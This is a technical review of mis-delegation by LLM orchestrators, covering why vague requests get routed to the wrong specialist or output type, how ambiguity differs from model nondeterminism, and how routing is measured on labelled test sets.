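# Mis-delegation by LLM orchestrators: how vague requests produce the wrong type of output, and what reduces it

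## How an orchestrator chooses a specialist, and what counts as a wrong choice

An orchestrator is a large language model (LLM) that reads a user's request and decides which specialist in a larger system should handle it. A specialist is an agent, a model or a software tool that produces one kind of result, such as a written answer, a chart, an image or a database query. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes an orchestrator for mine dispatchers that plans, delegates and writes up what the specialists return, but does no analysis itself. *AstroGenesis* (Sahakyan, Khachatryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an astrophysics system in which a supervisor model delegates to separate agents for literature, observational data and physical modelling. A chat assistant that can call an image generator or a document writer is also an orchestrator, on a smaller scale.

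The arrangement works well when the request makes clear what the user wants back. Many requests are underspecified because they name a topic but not the output type (text, a chart, an image, a slide deck, a document or code). The orchestrator then has to choose the output type itself. Mis-delegation happens when it sends the request to a specialist that produces a different type from the one the user wanted.

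### One request, four possible results

Suppose a company's assistant has four specialists, and someone types "Show me how sales went last quarter". The request gives a topic and a time period, but "show me" does little to indicate the output type, since people say it when they want a chart, a picture or an explanation.

| Specialist | What comes back | Who would be content with it |
|---|---|---|
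| Text answer | A few sentences with total sales, the change on the previous quarter and the strongest region | A manager who needs the figure before a phone call |
| Chart | Sales by month, as bars or a line | An analyst looking for a trend or a bad month |
| Slide deck | A file of eight or so slides with headings, charts and bullet points | Someone who has to present the quarter to the board |
| Image | A generated picture, perhaps an arrow rising over a row of shops, with no real figures in it | Almost nobody |

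The image is the only plainly bad choice here, though users of chat assistants do report getting unwanted images. The other three are reasonable readings of the request, and the right one depends on the user.

User studies support this for text and charts. In *Would You Like A Chart With That?* (Hearst and Tory, 2023; first presented in 2019), crowdworkers imagined asking a chatbot a question, such as whether weightlifting or taekwondo has more events, and picked the reply they liked best from four. Across the questions, 41% of choices were text alone and the rest were text with a chart. Most participants made the same choice between text and chart for both questions they saw (40 of 45 in one experiment and 36 of 44 in the other). One participant who preferred text took a question that didn't mention a chart to be a request for text alone: "If I wanted extra information like a chart or comparisons,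 I'd ask for that."

*Optimizing Data Delivery* (Luera, Siu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey, with about 250 data questions and tables as a third option. Participants chose tables 42% of the time, charts 36% and text 22%. People in decision-making roles chose tables about half the time, while analysts chose charts more often than any other role did. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to predict which format a given person would pick. Given only the question, it was right 36.7% of the time, close to random guessing among three options. Always answering "table" would have been right 42% of the time across the whole survey. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 48.7% when the prompt also included forty of the person's earlier choices and some facts about their experience and role.

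Two people can type the same request and want different things. Whether a delegation was wrong therefore depends on what the user wanted, and someone who sees only the request will sometimes be unable to tell. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4o, but a stronger model does not remove this difficulty.

### From the request to the artefact

To choose between specialists, an orchestrator needs to know what each one does. It learns this from the agent description, a short text written by the specialist's developer. In systems built on Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google published in April 2025 and that reached version 1.0 in March 2026, the description is in a machine-readable file called the agent card. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's contents, including a name, a description, a set of skills with optional example prompts, and the media types the agent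 can return, such as "text/plain" or "image/png". According to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a routing agent reads the skills when deciding whether to send work to a specialist, which makes the example prompts "closer to product copy than to documentation".

Other frameworks get the same effect without cards. Genkit, Google's toolkit for building AI applications, presents each specialist to the orchestrator as a tool with a name such as "delegate_to_researcher". Genkit's *Multi-agent delegation* advises developers to keep agent descriptions concrete, because they become the tool descriptions and the orchestrator has little other information to use when choosing.

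*EREBOTS 4.0* (Pacioni, Calvaresi and colleagues, 2026) describes how requests are routed in EREBOTS, an open-source, A2A-based framework for conversational assistants. The orchestrator fetches every agent card and puts the advertised capabilities into a routing prompt with the latest turns of the conversation. The model replies with the names of one or more specialists, and ordinary code checks those names against a list of registered agents and caps their number. If the model names none, the orchestrator answers the user itself. If it names one, the orchestrator relays that specialist's answer. If it names several, they work in parallel and the orchestrator combines their contributions.

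For the sales request, the model would compare "show me how sales went last quarter" with four descriptions, something like "answers questions about business data", "draws charts", "builds slide decks" and "creates images", and return one name. It has to infer an output type to choose, but that type is only implied by the name it returns. Routing decisions in AstroGenesis, by Sahakyan and colleagues, similarly contain the target agent, the reasoning behind the choice and sometimes a reply for the user, but no entry for the kind of result the user expects.

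A2A's fields for output types don't solve the problem, partly because media types are coarse. A chart of real sales and a generated picture of a rising arrow can both be PNG files. The calling software can also list the media types it will accept, but it sends that list with the message to a specialist, after the orchestrator has chosen one. The list also describes what the software can handle rather than what the user wants.

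After choosing a specialist, the orchestrator writes a delegated brief, the instruction that the specialist will work from. For the chart specialist it might be "Draw a bar chart of monthly revenue from July to September". Here the orchestrator has decided on bars, months, and revenue rather than units sold, none of which the user specified. Systems differ in how much of the user's original request reaches the specialist. When EREBOTS calls several specialists at once, each receives the user's request and a note on what the others are doing. Genkit has a setting that forwards recent messages from the conversation. The specialist then returns an artefact, which the orchestrator passes on or includes in a longer answer.

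The router, the part of the orchestrator that chooses the specialist, can also abstain, which means asking the user or falling back on a safe default instead of choosing. *Agent WARPP* (2025) includes a complete prompt for a customer-service orchestrator, and its first step is to ask questions if the client's intent is unclear. "Intent" there means one item from a fixed list of services, so this step doesn't cover requests that are clear about the service but leave the output type open, such as the sales request.

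### Keyword rules, a model, or both

*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) compares the three kinds of router in an IBM system for engineers who monitor computer services. A keyword router looks for particular words in the request and uses the matching rule to choose a specialist. It is predictable and uses little compute. A model router gives the request and the agent cards to an LLM, which chooses the specialist. It can take the whole sentence into account and needs no new rules when a developer adds a specialist. A hybrid router tries the rules first and uses the LLM only if no rule matches.

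One weakness of the hybrid is that it skips the model whenever a rule fires, even where the model would have chosen correctly. In IBM's routing test, this happened with requests for data that began with "Show me", which the rules sent to the chart agent.

In the running example, suppose the company's hybrid router has a rule that "show" means a chart. "Show me how sales went last quarter" then always goes to the chart specialist, which suits the analyst but not the manager on the phone. If the manager instead types "How did sales go last quarter?", a request for the same information, no rule applies and the model chooses the specialist.

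Siddharth and colleagues recommend keeping rules for patterns that are almost never ambiguous, or passing them to the model as hints. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) reverses the order. The model first proposes what the user wants and which agents should respond, and rules then refine the proposal. One set of rules can add a purpose that the model missed if explicit words in the query support it, but cannot remove anything the model predicted. If one of these rules added a purpose by mistake, the sales manager would get an unneeded chart along with the text that answers the question.

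### The wrong specialist, or the wrong brief

The most obvious way an orchestrator can fail is by choosing the wrong specialist, such as sending a request to the slide-deck agent when the manager wanted two sentences. It can also choose the right specialist and then write a brief that changes the task.

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where an orchestrator changed what a simple factual question was about. The orchestrator passed each question to an executor, a second copy of the same model with web search. One question asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, wrote a brief asking when the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron came out. The executor answered 2015, which is correct for the song but not for the book. In another case, the brief called *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel,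 a film. The executor saw the novel three times in its search results but still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted that answer.

For books published after the model's training data ended, GPT-5 often added a medium (book, song, film) to the brief. Only 4–6% of those additions were correct, compared with 63% when the same model ran the searches itself instead of delegating them. The executor in these experiments always returned a short factual answer, so the figures measure changes in subject, not in output type. The same mechanism applies to output type, though. The orchestrator fills a gap in the request with a guess, and the specialist receives the guess as an instruction. A text specialist told to "outline a presentation on third-quarter sales" will produce something that looks very much like the result of sending a slide deck request to the wrong specialist.

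Briefs can also leave out background the recipient needs, or send one role the instructions for another role's file. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), which tests how well models write instructions for teams of agents, documents both failures. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) identifies recurring delegation failures in office workflows, including handing over a request with too little information, not delegating at all, and delegating at the wrong moment.

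Strictly speaking, mis-delegation means only choosing the wrong specialist. A distorted brief is worth discussing alongside it because users may be unable to tell the two problems apart, but they need different fixes. A clearer agent description can correct the choice of specialist, but it doesn't help if the orchestrator then garbles the brief. Developers can tell which problem occurred if the system logs both the routing decision and the text of the brief.

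### Failures of other kinds

Some disappointing results come from a specialist doing its job badly rather than from delegation. When Siddharth and colleagues re-tested their chart agent with current models, they found that its prompt forbade formatting that the next program required, so the agent as shipped would have produced no charts, even with perfect routing.

A system may also be unable to produce what the user asked for. The same chart agent can draw five types of chart. When engineers asked it for histograms and box plots, which are not among the five, the model substituted one of the types it could draw. There was no better specialist to choose, although the result looks like mis-delegation to a user who receives a chart they didn't request. The fault was in not telling the user about the substitution.

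Deliberate manipulation is also a separate matter. If orchestrators choose specialists by reading their descriptions, someone could write a description designed to attract requests that belong elsewhere. That is a security problem. Mis-delegation, as the term is used here, can happen without an adversary when an orchestrator guesses wrong about an ordinary request.

### Why wording and chance matter

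Engineers call a system robust if its behaviour does not change in response to differences that should not matter. Mis-delegation is a robustness problem because an orchestrator can choose a different specialist when a request says "show me how" instead of "how did", or even when the request is identical. Model variability is variation in the choice made for the same request across runs, wordings, models or serving software.

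Some of the randomness in an orchestrator's choice is deliberate. The supervisor in AstroGenesis runs at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model pick its words partly at random. Sahakyan and colleagues chose this setting to allow some flexibility with ambiguous or incomplete queries. Several specialists are plausible for such queries, so they are where randomness can most easily change the supervisor's choice.

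Turning off randomness does not guarantee that a model will give the same answer each time. Siddharth and colleagues set their models to always take the most probable next word, but still warn that the same request can return slightly different answers on IBM's hosting platform. They also found that the same Llama model ignored the results of its tool calls behind one gateway (the software that passes requests to the model) but had not behind another. That fault was in a specialist rather than the router, but an LLM-based router depends on the same kind of software.

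Ordinary software tests can miss a wrong choice of specialist. Pacioni and colleagues report that EREBOTS passes 567 automated tests, but the routing tests replace the model's reply with a prepared one, so they confirm only that a request reaches the chosen specialist. As the developers point out, whether the model would choose the right specialist is a separate question. Measuring that would take a fixed model, fixed prompts and a set number of repetitions.

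## Theory: why vague requests lead to wrong and inconsistent choices

The two likely causes of mis-delegation are ambiguity, when a request fits several output types, and model variability. They often occur together but need different remedies. A simple decision model, with numbers invented for illustration, helps to separate them.

### A limit on guessing

Suppose many users type "Show me how sales went last quarter". Half want a text answer, 30% a chart and 20% a slide deck, so the shares p are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The router receives only the words, which are the same for everyone, so it cannot treat the three groups differently.

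A router that receives only the words of a request can always choose the same specialist or pick one at random. If it picks text, chart and deck with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, its chance of being right is q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of requests for which each output is correct. This is a weighted average of the three shares, so it cannot exceed the largest. The router's error rate is therefore at least 1 minus the largest p, which is 50% here.

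| Router | Wrong output type | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses text, the likeliest type | 50% | 0% |
| Chooses at random in proportion to p | 62% | 62% |
| Always chooses the slide deck | 80% | 0% |

The random router is right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. Two of its runs also agree 38% of the time, because it chooses each type of output as often as users want it. The router that always chooses the deck is perfectly consistent but has the highest error rate of the three, so a consistent router is not necessarily accurate.

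The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that even a "perfect model" cannot resolve an ambiguous prompt. Hearst and Tory found that real users can also be divided, in their case over text and charts.

Extra information can lower the limit. If the router's input shows that the user is preparing for a board meeting, the relevant shares are those among people preparing for board meetings, most of whom may want a deck. Luera and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind when they gave GPT-4o information about a person's role and earlier choices.

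### What mistakes and questions cost

Error rates count every mistake equally. Suppose we instead measure the time the user loses, with 120 seconds for a wrong artefact and 10 for a clarifying question. With the best guess, the user loses 120 × (1 − largest p) seconds on average. Asking saves time when this exceeds 10, that is, when the largest p is below 11/12, or about 0.92. For the sales request, the best guess loses the user 60 seconds on average, so asking saves 50.

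*R2V Agent* (2026) derives a threshold of the same form for a small model that can hand a step to a larger one. The small model should hand over the step when its chance of failing is at least the extra cost of using the larger model divided by the cost of a failure. In the sales example, that ratio is 10/120.

The best guess depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on which type of output is most likely. Suppose 60% of users want a slide deck and 40% want text. An unwanted deck wastes 120 seconds, since the user has to wait for it, open it and ask again, while an unwanted text answer wastes only 10. Choosing the deck then wastes 0.4 × 120 = 48 seconds on average, and choosing text wastes 0.6 × 10 = 6. Text is the better guess even though most users want the deck, and it stays better until about 92% of them do.

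A text answer is also better than asking here, because the question takes 10 seconds and the text answer takes 6 on average. A router that always asks when the largest p is below 0.92 would still ask.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for such decisions. The agent first works out the expected value of its best action given its current beliefs. Then, for each possible answer to a question, it updates its beliefs and works out the expected value of its best action again. The question is worth the average of these new values minus the original one, and the agent asks only if that exceeds the burden of asking. The question is worth 60 seconds in the first sales example and 6 in the second, and asking takes 10 in both, so the agent asks only in the first.

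Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the beliefs and simulate the answers in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included agents that ask when their confidence falls below a threshold, which developers had to retune for each task and each penalty for asking.

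Which question an agent should ask also depends on how much a mistake would matter. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the best question is not necessarily about whatever the agent is least sure of. An orchestrator might be least sure whether to draw the sales chart with bars or a line, but a wrong guess there would matter little. Asking "Do you want a short answer or a slide deck?" would be more useful.

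### When the reply or the confidence is wrong

The threshold of 0.92 assumes that the user's reply always leads to the right artefact. But users may misread the options or not know what they want until they see it. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies how personalised agents should treat apparent changes in a user's preferences, models replies that can be wrong but offers no evidence on how accurate real replies are. If one reply in ten led to the wrong artefact in the sales example, asking would take 10 + 0.1 × 120 = 22 seconds on average. It would then save time only when the largest p was below about 0.82.

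The threshold also assumes that the router has the true value of p. In practice it has only its own confidence estimate, which is useful if it is well calibrated. For a well-calibrated router, about 80% of the choices made with 80% confidence are right. An overconfident router skips questions it should ask. If every wrong artefact wastes 120 seconds and the router is 95% confident in a choice that suits only 60% of users, it will guess, wasting an average of 48 seconds, instead of spending 10 seconds asking.

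Language models are often poorly calibrated, according to the review of earlier work in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026). *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline, though two did better than the human tester. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much larger for weak models on hard questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that got only 16–29% of a difficult test right reported confidence 60–78 points above their accuracy.

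Developers can correct confidence scores by comparing past scores with past results, but that may not be enough for routing. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) examined systems that use confidence to choose between agents' answers and found that such corrections brought confidence closer to actual accuracy without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After correction, one model's average confidence and accuracy were both about 49%, but its scores were barely more informative than a constant 49%. A router with scores like these would be calibrated but unable to identify the requests it should ask about.

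A model's confidence is least reliable on ambiguous requests, where a router most needs a reliable signal. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested six ways of measuring a model's uncertainty about its answers. High uncertainty went with a high error rate on clear questions, but on ambiguous questions the error rate was about the same whether uncertainty was high or low.

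The same scores were also poor at detecting ambiguity. For one small model, they separated ambiguous from clear questions in a standard dataset hardly better than chance (about 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model's internal activations did better, at up to 0.73. Nikas and colleagues used such internal signals to guide further training, which greatly improved calibration on question answering. Neither team tested a choice between specialists.

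### Telling ambiguity from variability

In the decision model, ambiguity is the spread of p across users and variability is the spread of q across runs. Of the random router's 62% error rate, 50 points come from ambiguity, and no router can avoid them without more information. The other 12 come from variability, and a router that always chose text would avoid them. A router can also exceed the 50% minimum by consistently preferring the wrong type, as the router that always chooses the deck does.

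Four checks help to find out which cause is at work in a real system.

| Check | Keep the same | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request word for word | Wording, model and settings | Randomness in the model or the software that runs it |
| Reword it without changing the meaning | Model and settings | Sensitivity to wording, possibly because of ambiguity |
| Try another model | Wording and settings | Models with different default choices |
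| Ask several people what they would want | Wording | Ambiguity in the request |

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, used versions of the first three checks on factual questions and maths problems. They collected five answers each from rewordings, differently trained copies of the model and repeated runs, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. On factual questions, disagreement between rewordings predicted a 27-billion-parameter model's errors better than disagreement between repeated runs did (0.76 against 0.64, where 0.5 is again chance). For an 8-billion-parameter model, repeated runs were slightly better.

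They also warn that the causes overlap. An ambiguous prompt can spread the model's probabilities over several readings, which makes repeated runs differ more. Variation between runs may therefore result from ambiguity.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that agents used tools less consistently when tasks were vague. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each ran 19 office-style tasks ten times at temperature 1. Four tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Yagubyan scored how similar the sequence of tools was from run to run, with 1 meaning identical. The score averaged 0.79 on vague tasks and 0.89 on clear ones. If each run made a single delegation, this score would be the share of pairs of runs that chose the same specialist. The details passed to the tools varied more, scoring 0.52 on vague tasks and 0.72 on clear ones.

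Yagubyan concludes that clearer tasks improve consistency more than changing the model does. The data support this for the details passed to tools, where differences between models were not statistically significant, but less well for the choice of tools, where models did differ. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.54 on vague tasks, while the commercial models all scored above 0.80. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four vague tasks. Groups of runs with more consistent tool choices were correct more often (90% against 61%), but a vague task can have several good solutions, so some of the variation may have been harmless.

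A model's choice can also change with the wording when the request is clear. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models the same questions in five wordings. One question was how many heavy atoms a molecule has, which has a single right answer. Qwen3-8B called the counting tool under four wordings and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. When the prompt already contained the tool's result, it answered correctly under all five. Some of the other models called tools about equally often whatever the wording. The choice in this study was whether to use a tool, not which type of output to produce, but the result shows that a request can fail a rewording check without being ambiguous.

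Conversely, a router might return a chart on every run and for every wording while half the users want text. Only the fourth check would reveal this, and a model's uncertainty is a poor substitute for it. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found only weak to moderate correlations, from 0.24 to 0.55, between a model's uncertainty and disagreement among people in image labelling.

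### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model can give different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness by always choosing the most probable next token (a word or part of a word).

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large open model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

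The answers differed because of the other requests the server was handling. Servers process several users' requests together in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes which token scores highest. When Thinking Machines Lab used routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

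This fix makes the model slower. In a separate speed test, the lab's improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running open models. Developers who rent a model through a provider may not have this option. *GYROval* (2026) notes that hosted services don't guarantee identical answers, and Anthropic's documentation warns that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models don't accept temperature zero, and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected any temperature setting on the service used for *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026).

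Average scores can understate how much results vary for individual users. *MemCode* (2026) reports that overall accuracy varied by only 0.84 percentage points across six repeats of a 1,540-question memory test at temperature zero. Two of the runs differed by a single correct answer overall because changes in individual answers largely cancelled out. One scored about one point higher than the other on questions about time and one point lower on open questions.

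In a more extreme case, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated a test on financial tables at temperature zero and found that 49% of the answers changed, although the comparisons between models barely changed. In three of their multiple-choice tests, at most 7% of answers changed. A router with a steady average score could likewise send the same user's request to different specialists on different days.

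These small numerical differences matter most when no token is nearly certain. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts 50 times on several models and types of hardware and tracked each token's probability. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, because a small change in the underlying scores has more effect when several tokens are plausible.

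An ambiguous request is likely to put several specialists in that middle range. At temperature zero, though, a small shift changes the choice only if the top two are nearly tied. A router that gives text 0.50 and a chart 0.30 should nearly always choose text, while one that gives them 0.41 and 0.40 could choose either. Reasoning models have more opportunities to diverge because they write a long chain of thought before naming a specialist, and an early difference can grow.

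### Whether a model should control the choice

Qi, Zhang and colleagues argue in *LLM-as-Code* (2026) that such variability results from a design mistake. They divide an agent's work into two kinds. Looping, branching and ordering steps must happen exactly as specified, and ordinary code does this perfectly. Understanding language, writing and making judgements have no single correct output, and language models are good at them. Most agent frameworks give both kinds to the model, which Qi and colleagues call a "category error" because it makes every decision about what to do next a random draw.

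Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step goes right 98% of the time and the steps are independent, only about 36% of fifty-step runs contain no mistakes. A better model makes fewer mistakes per step but isn't guaranteed to avoid them all. Requiring a fixed answer format doesn't solve this either, because a correctly formatted decision can still be wrong. The proposed alternative is for code to run the workflow and call the model only where a step needs judgement.

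Qi and colleagues report results for a computer-use agent on three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent succeeded 86.8% of the time within 15 steps when code was in control, compared with 72.1% within 100 steps when the model was in control. The new design also changed how the agent manages its context, so the gain may not come from code control alone.

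The argument is strongest for steps that must always happen, such as checking that a specialist exists or getting the user's approval before building a deck. It is weaker for choosing a specialist, because that choice depends on what the user meant, and Qi and colleagues leave interpreting language to the model. In their design, code can prompt the model for the next stage and then branch on its output. For the sales request, the model would still have to choose between text, a chart and a deck.

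Replacing the LLM with fixed rules avoids random choice, but rules misroute requests too, as IBM's keyword router did with "Show me". Because rules give the same result each time for the same request, developers can reproduce and correct a wrong choice, and users can learn which wording gets them a chart. In the decision model, a router that always chose text would also avoid the 12 points of error that random choice adds.

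*ORCH* (2026) describes a fully deterministic orchestrator for multiple-choice and maths problems, with fixed routing rules, fixed tie-breaks and temperature zero. These problems have the same right answer for every user. If a similarly deterministic router received only the words of the sales request, it would give every user the same output type, and at least half of them would want a different one.

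## Tests of routing and output type on labelled requests

In a labelled test, researchers label each request in advance with the correct specialist or output type, then count how often the orchestrator's choice matches the label. Researchers can use these tests to compare routers on the same requests, but each request needs a single right answer, and an underspecified request may not have one.

### IBM's test with 351 requests

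The IBM test by Siddharth and colleagues comes closest to measuring mis-delegation, because two of its specialists return different things for requests that can sound alike. It has 351 requests of the kind an engineer might send, each labelled with one of four specialists.

| Specialist | What it returns | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Schema mapping | A list of matching fields in two products' data | 289 |
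| Data query | A query that fetches particular data | 30 |
| Visualization | Charts | 29 |
| Trace pruning | A plan for discarding some stored activity records to save money | 3 |

The team ran the requests through a keyword router, a model router and a hybrid router. The keyword router used the system's own rules unchanged. The model router was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with the orchestrator's instructions and the agent cards in its prompt. The team counted the first specialist the model tried to message as its choice. IBM's system uses the hybrid router in practice.

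The keyword router's accuracy was above 0.9, yet it almost never routed requests labelled as data queries correctly. Most of those requests opened with words such as "Show me" or "Display distribution", and the rules sent them to the chart specialist or to no specialist at all. The model router got most of these data queries right, and its overall accuracy was 0.943, or about 331 of the 351 requests. The hybrid scored slightly lower because its rules sometimes overrode the model. The difference between the two is small and comes from a single run, so its exact size means little.

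The test is good evidence that a rule built on a word like "show" will misroute requests. It is weaker evidence of how often users would get the wrong type of output. Only 59 requests have a data or chart label. The schema mapping requests make up 82% of the set, and nearly all of them start with "map", which leaves little doubt about the intended output.

The labels are also questionable because they came from the program that generated the requests, and no engineer said what they would have wanted. This matters most for the requests that the keyword router got wrong. Someone who types "Display distribution" could easily want a chart, but the test counts a chart as a mistake if the label was "data query". Siddharth and colleagues list the generated labels as a limitation and add that real operators may phrase their requests less regularly.

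Scoring only the first message can also give the wrong result when a router calls two specialists. When an engineer asks a broad question about a system's health, IBM's orchestrator retrieves the data and then calls the chart specialist. If a model router handled "Show me" requests the same way, it would message the data specialist first and the chart specialist second. The test would mark this as right on a request labelled "data", even though the engineer would get a chart, and as wrong on a request labelled "chart".

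### Accuracy and macro-F1

A router that always chose schema mapping would be right 289 times out of 351, an accuracy of 0.82, but it would fail every request for data or a chart. Siddharth and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which gives each specialist equal weight.

Macro-F1 is the average of the specialists' F1 scores. Each F1 score combines a specialist's precision, the share of the requests it received that belonged to it, and its recall, the share of the requests belonging to it that it received. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. The calculation for the router that always chooses schema mapping is as follows.

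| Specialist | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema mapping | 289/351 = 0.823 | 289/289 = 1 | 0.903 |
| Data query | Received no requests | 0 | 0 |
| Visualization | Received no requests | 0 | 0 |
| Trace pruning | Received no requests | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.903/4, or about 0.23. The model router scored 0.827, so it was doing far more than exploiting the common label.

Even so, its accuracy of 0.943 makes it look better than it is. It made about 20 mistakes, and if all of them were on the 62 requests that were not schema mapping, it misrouted almost a third of those.

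Macro-F1 has the opposite weakness, since a few rare requests can dominate it. Trace pruning has only three requests but makes up a quarter of the score. If a router failed to route one of them and handled everything else perfectly, its F1 for trace pruning would fall from 1 to 0.8, lowering macro-F1 by 0.05. Failing to route one schema mapping request would lower it by less than 0.001. Siddharth and colleagues give no separate result for trace pruning because three requests are too few, but those three still count towards the model router's macro-F1 of 0.827. Failing to route two of them could account for 0.125 of the 0.173 between that score and a perfect one.

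Accuracy is the better guide to how many users a router serves well if the test has the same mix of requests as real use, which a generated test set doesn't guarantee. For mis-delegation, the recall for each specialist is often the most useful figure. The keyword router's very low recall on data queries clearly shows the "Show me" problem, which both summary scores partly hide.

### A fault between the model and the server

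A routing score would not reveal the fault, mentioned earlier, that kept a Llama model behind one gateway from receiving its tools' results. The fault occurred in the trace pruning specialist, which calls tools to look up costs and compare ways of discarding records. On IBM's hosting platform, the template that turns a conversation into the model's input dropped the tools' results whenever the conversation included a system message (the developer's standing instructions). Without them, the model repeated the same call until the software stopped it.

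Siddharth and colleagues fixed the fault by moving the instructions, word for word, into the user's first message. The agent then solved 22 of 30 test scenarios. It called the expected tools in 23, so most of its remaining failures came from choosing the wrong tool, such as looking up cloud costs when it needed the costs of individual applications or teams.

The routing test used the same model on the same platform, but it scored only the first message, before any specialist had replied, so the fault should not have affected the scores. The fault could affect a working orchestrator that reads one specialist's answer before deciding whether to call another. A high score on first choices is not evidence that those later decisions are correct.

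An earlier evaluation of the same system would have missed both kinds of failure. It checked only whether agents responded, and an agent that returns no chart or calls the wrong tool still responds.

### Health questions with several parts

The health check-up assistant in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* did well on a stricter measure. Its orchestrator can call several specialists for one question, and a question counted as correct only if the set of specialists called matched the label exactly. The orchestrator chose the right set for 113 of 120 questions in Korean (94.2%). The labels required 277 specialist calls, and the reported precision of 0.979 and recall of 0.989 imply that the orchestrator made about six unnecessary calls and missed three.

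These questions were complicated but not vague. Each combined two to four requirements. For example, a typical user might ask the assistant to review a blood pressure trend, say whether it is worrying and suggest lifestyle changes. Each part points to a specialist, whereas "Show me how sales went last quarter" does not indicate which specialist to use. The test also left out hospital searches, small talk and requests that the assistant should refuse.

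All the specialists in the test answer in text, so a wrong choice adds or omits a passage but can't give the user an unwanted chart or file. The result is evidence that a router can split up a clearly stated request, but it is little evidence about output type. The test also measured the whole router, including the rules that add purposes the model missed, so the model alone may do worse.

The researchers also tested a version that had to choose a single specialist, which is closer to the choice in the sales example. Any specialist on the label's list counted as correct, but the router chose one that was not on the list for 28 of the 120 questions, a precision of only 0.767. The questions were the same, so the difference came from having to reduce each one to a single purpose. The router may have picked a broad category that seemed to cover the whole question.

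### Text or picture

Some tests label each request directly with the correct output type. *DialogGen* (2024), by researchers at Tencent and two Chinese universities, includes an early example, a benchmark for assistants that can both chat and draw. It has 9,957 three-round conversations. In each round, the user sends either text or text with an image, and the right reply is either text or an image. That makes four possible combinations per round and 64 per conversation. GPT-4 wrote the requests, which cover 13 topics and seven kinds of image editing.

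The main measure is modality switching accuracy, where a modality is a type of content such as text or images. For round i and scenario j,

Accᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ₁ + cᵢⱼ₂ + … ) / nᵢⱼ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of requests, and each c is 1 if the reply was of the right type and 0 otherwise. The content of the reply makes no difference. The table gives results in per cent for requests without an image attached, with the average for all four scenarios in the last column.

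| System | Text wanted, round 1 | Text wanted, round 3 | Image wanted, round 1 | Image wanted, round 3 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, no extra training | 92.5 | 78.2 | 7.4 | 28.0 | 52.0 |
| NExT-GPT | 74.9 | 96.1 | 59.4 | 16.9 | 63.5 |
| SEED-LLaMA | 94.7 | 99.0 | 89.7 | 74.8 | 90.8 |
| DialogGen, early version | 80.0 | 64.9 | 97.7 | 98.8 | 87.5 |
| DialogGen, final version | 95.0 | 95.2 | 96.9 | 97.5 | 97.2 |

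These systems are old and much weaker than current models, but their pattern of errors is still useful. SEED-LLaMA and the early version of DialogGen had similar averages but made opposite errors. By the third round, SEED-LLaMA failed to draw for a quarter of the users who wanted an image, while the early DialogGen drew for about a third of those who wanted text. A developer could not tell from the average alone whether the system should draw more or less often.

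NExT-GPT could also produce audio and video. The researchers suggest that it often responded to hints that the user wanted something other than text by making one of these instead of a picture. An orchestrator with more specialists to choose from also has to identify which kind of non-text output the user wants.

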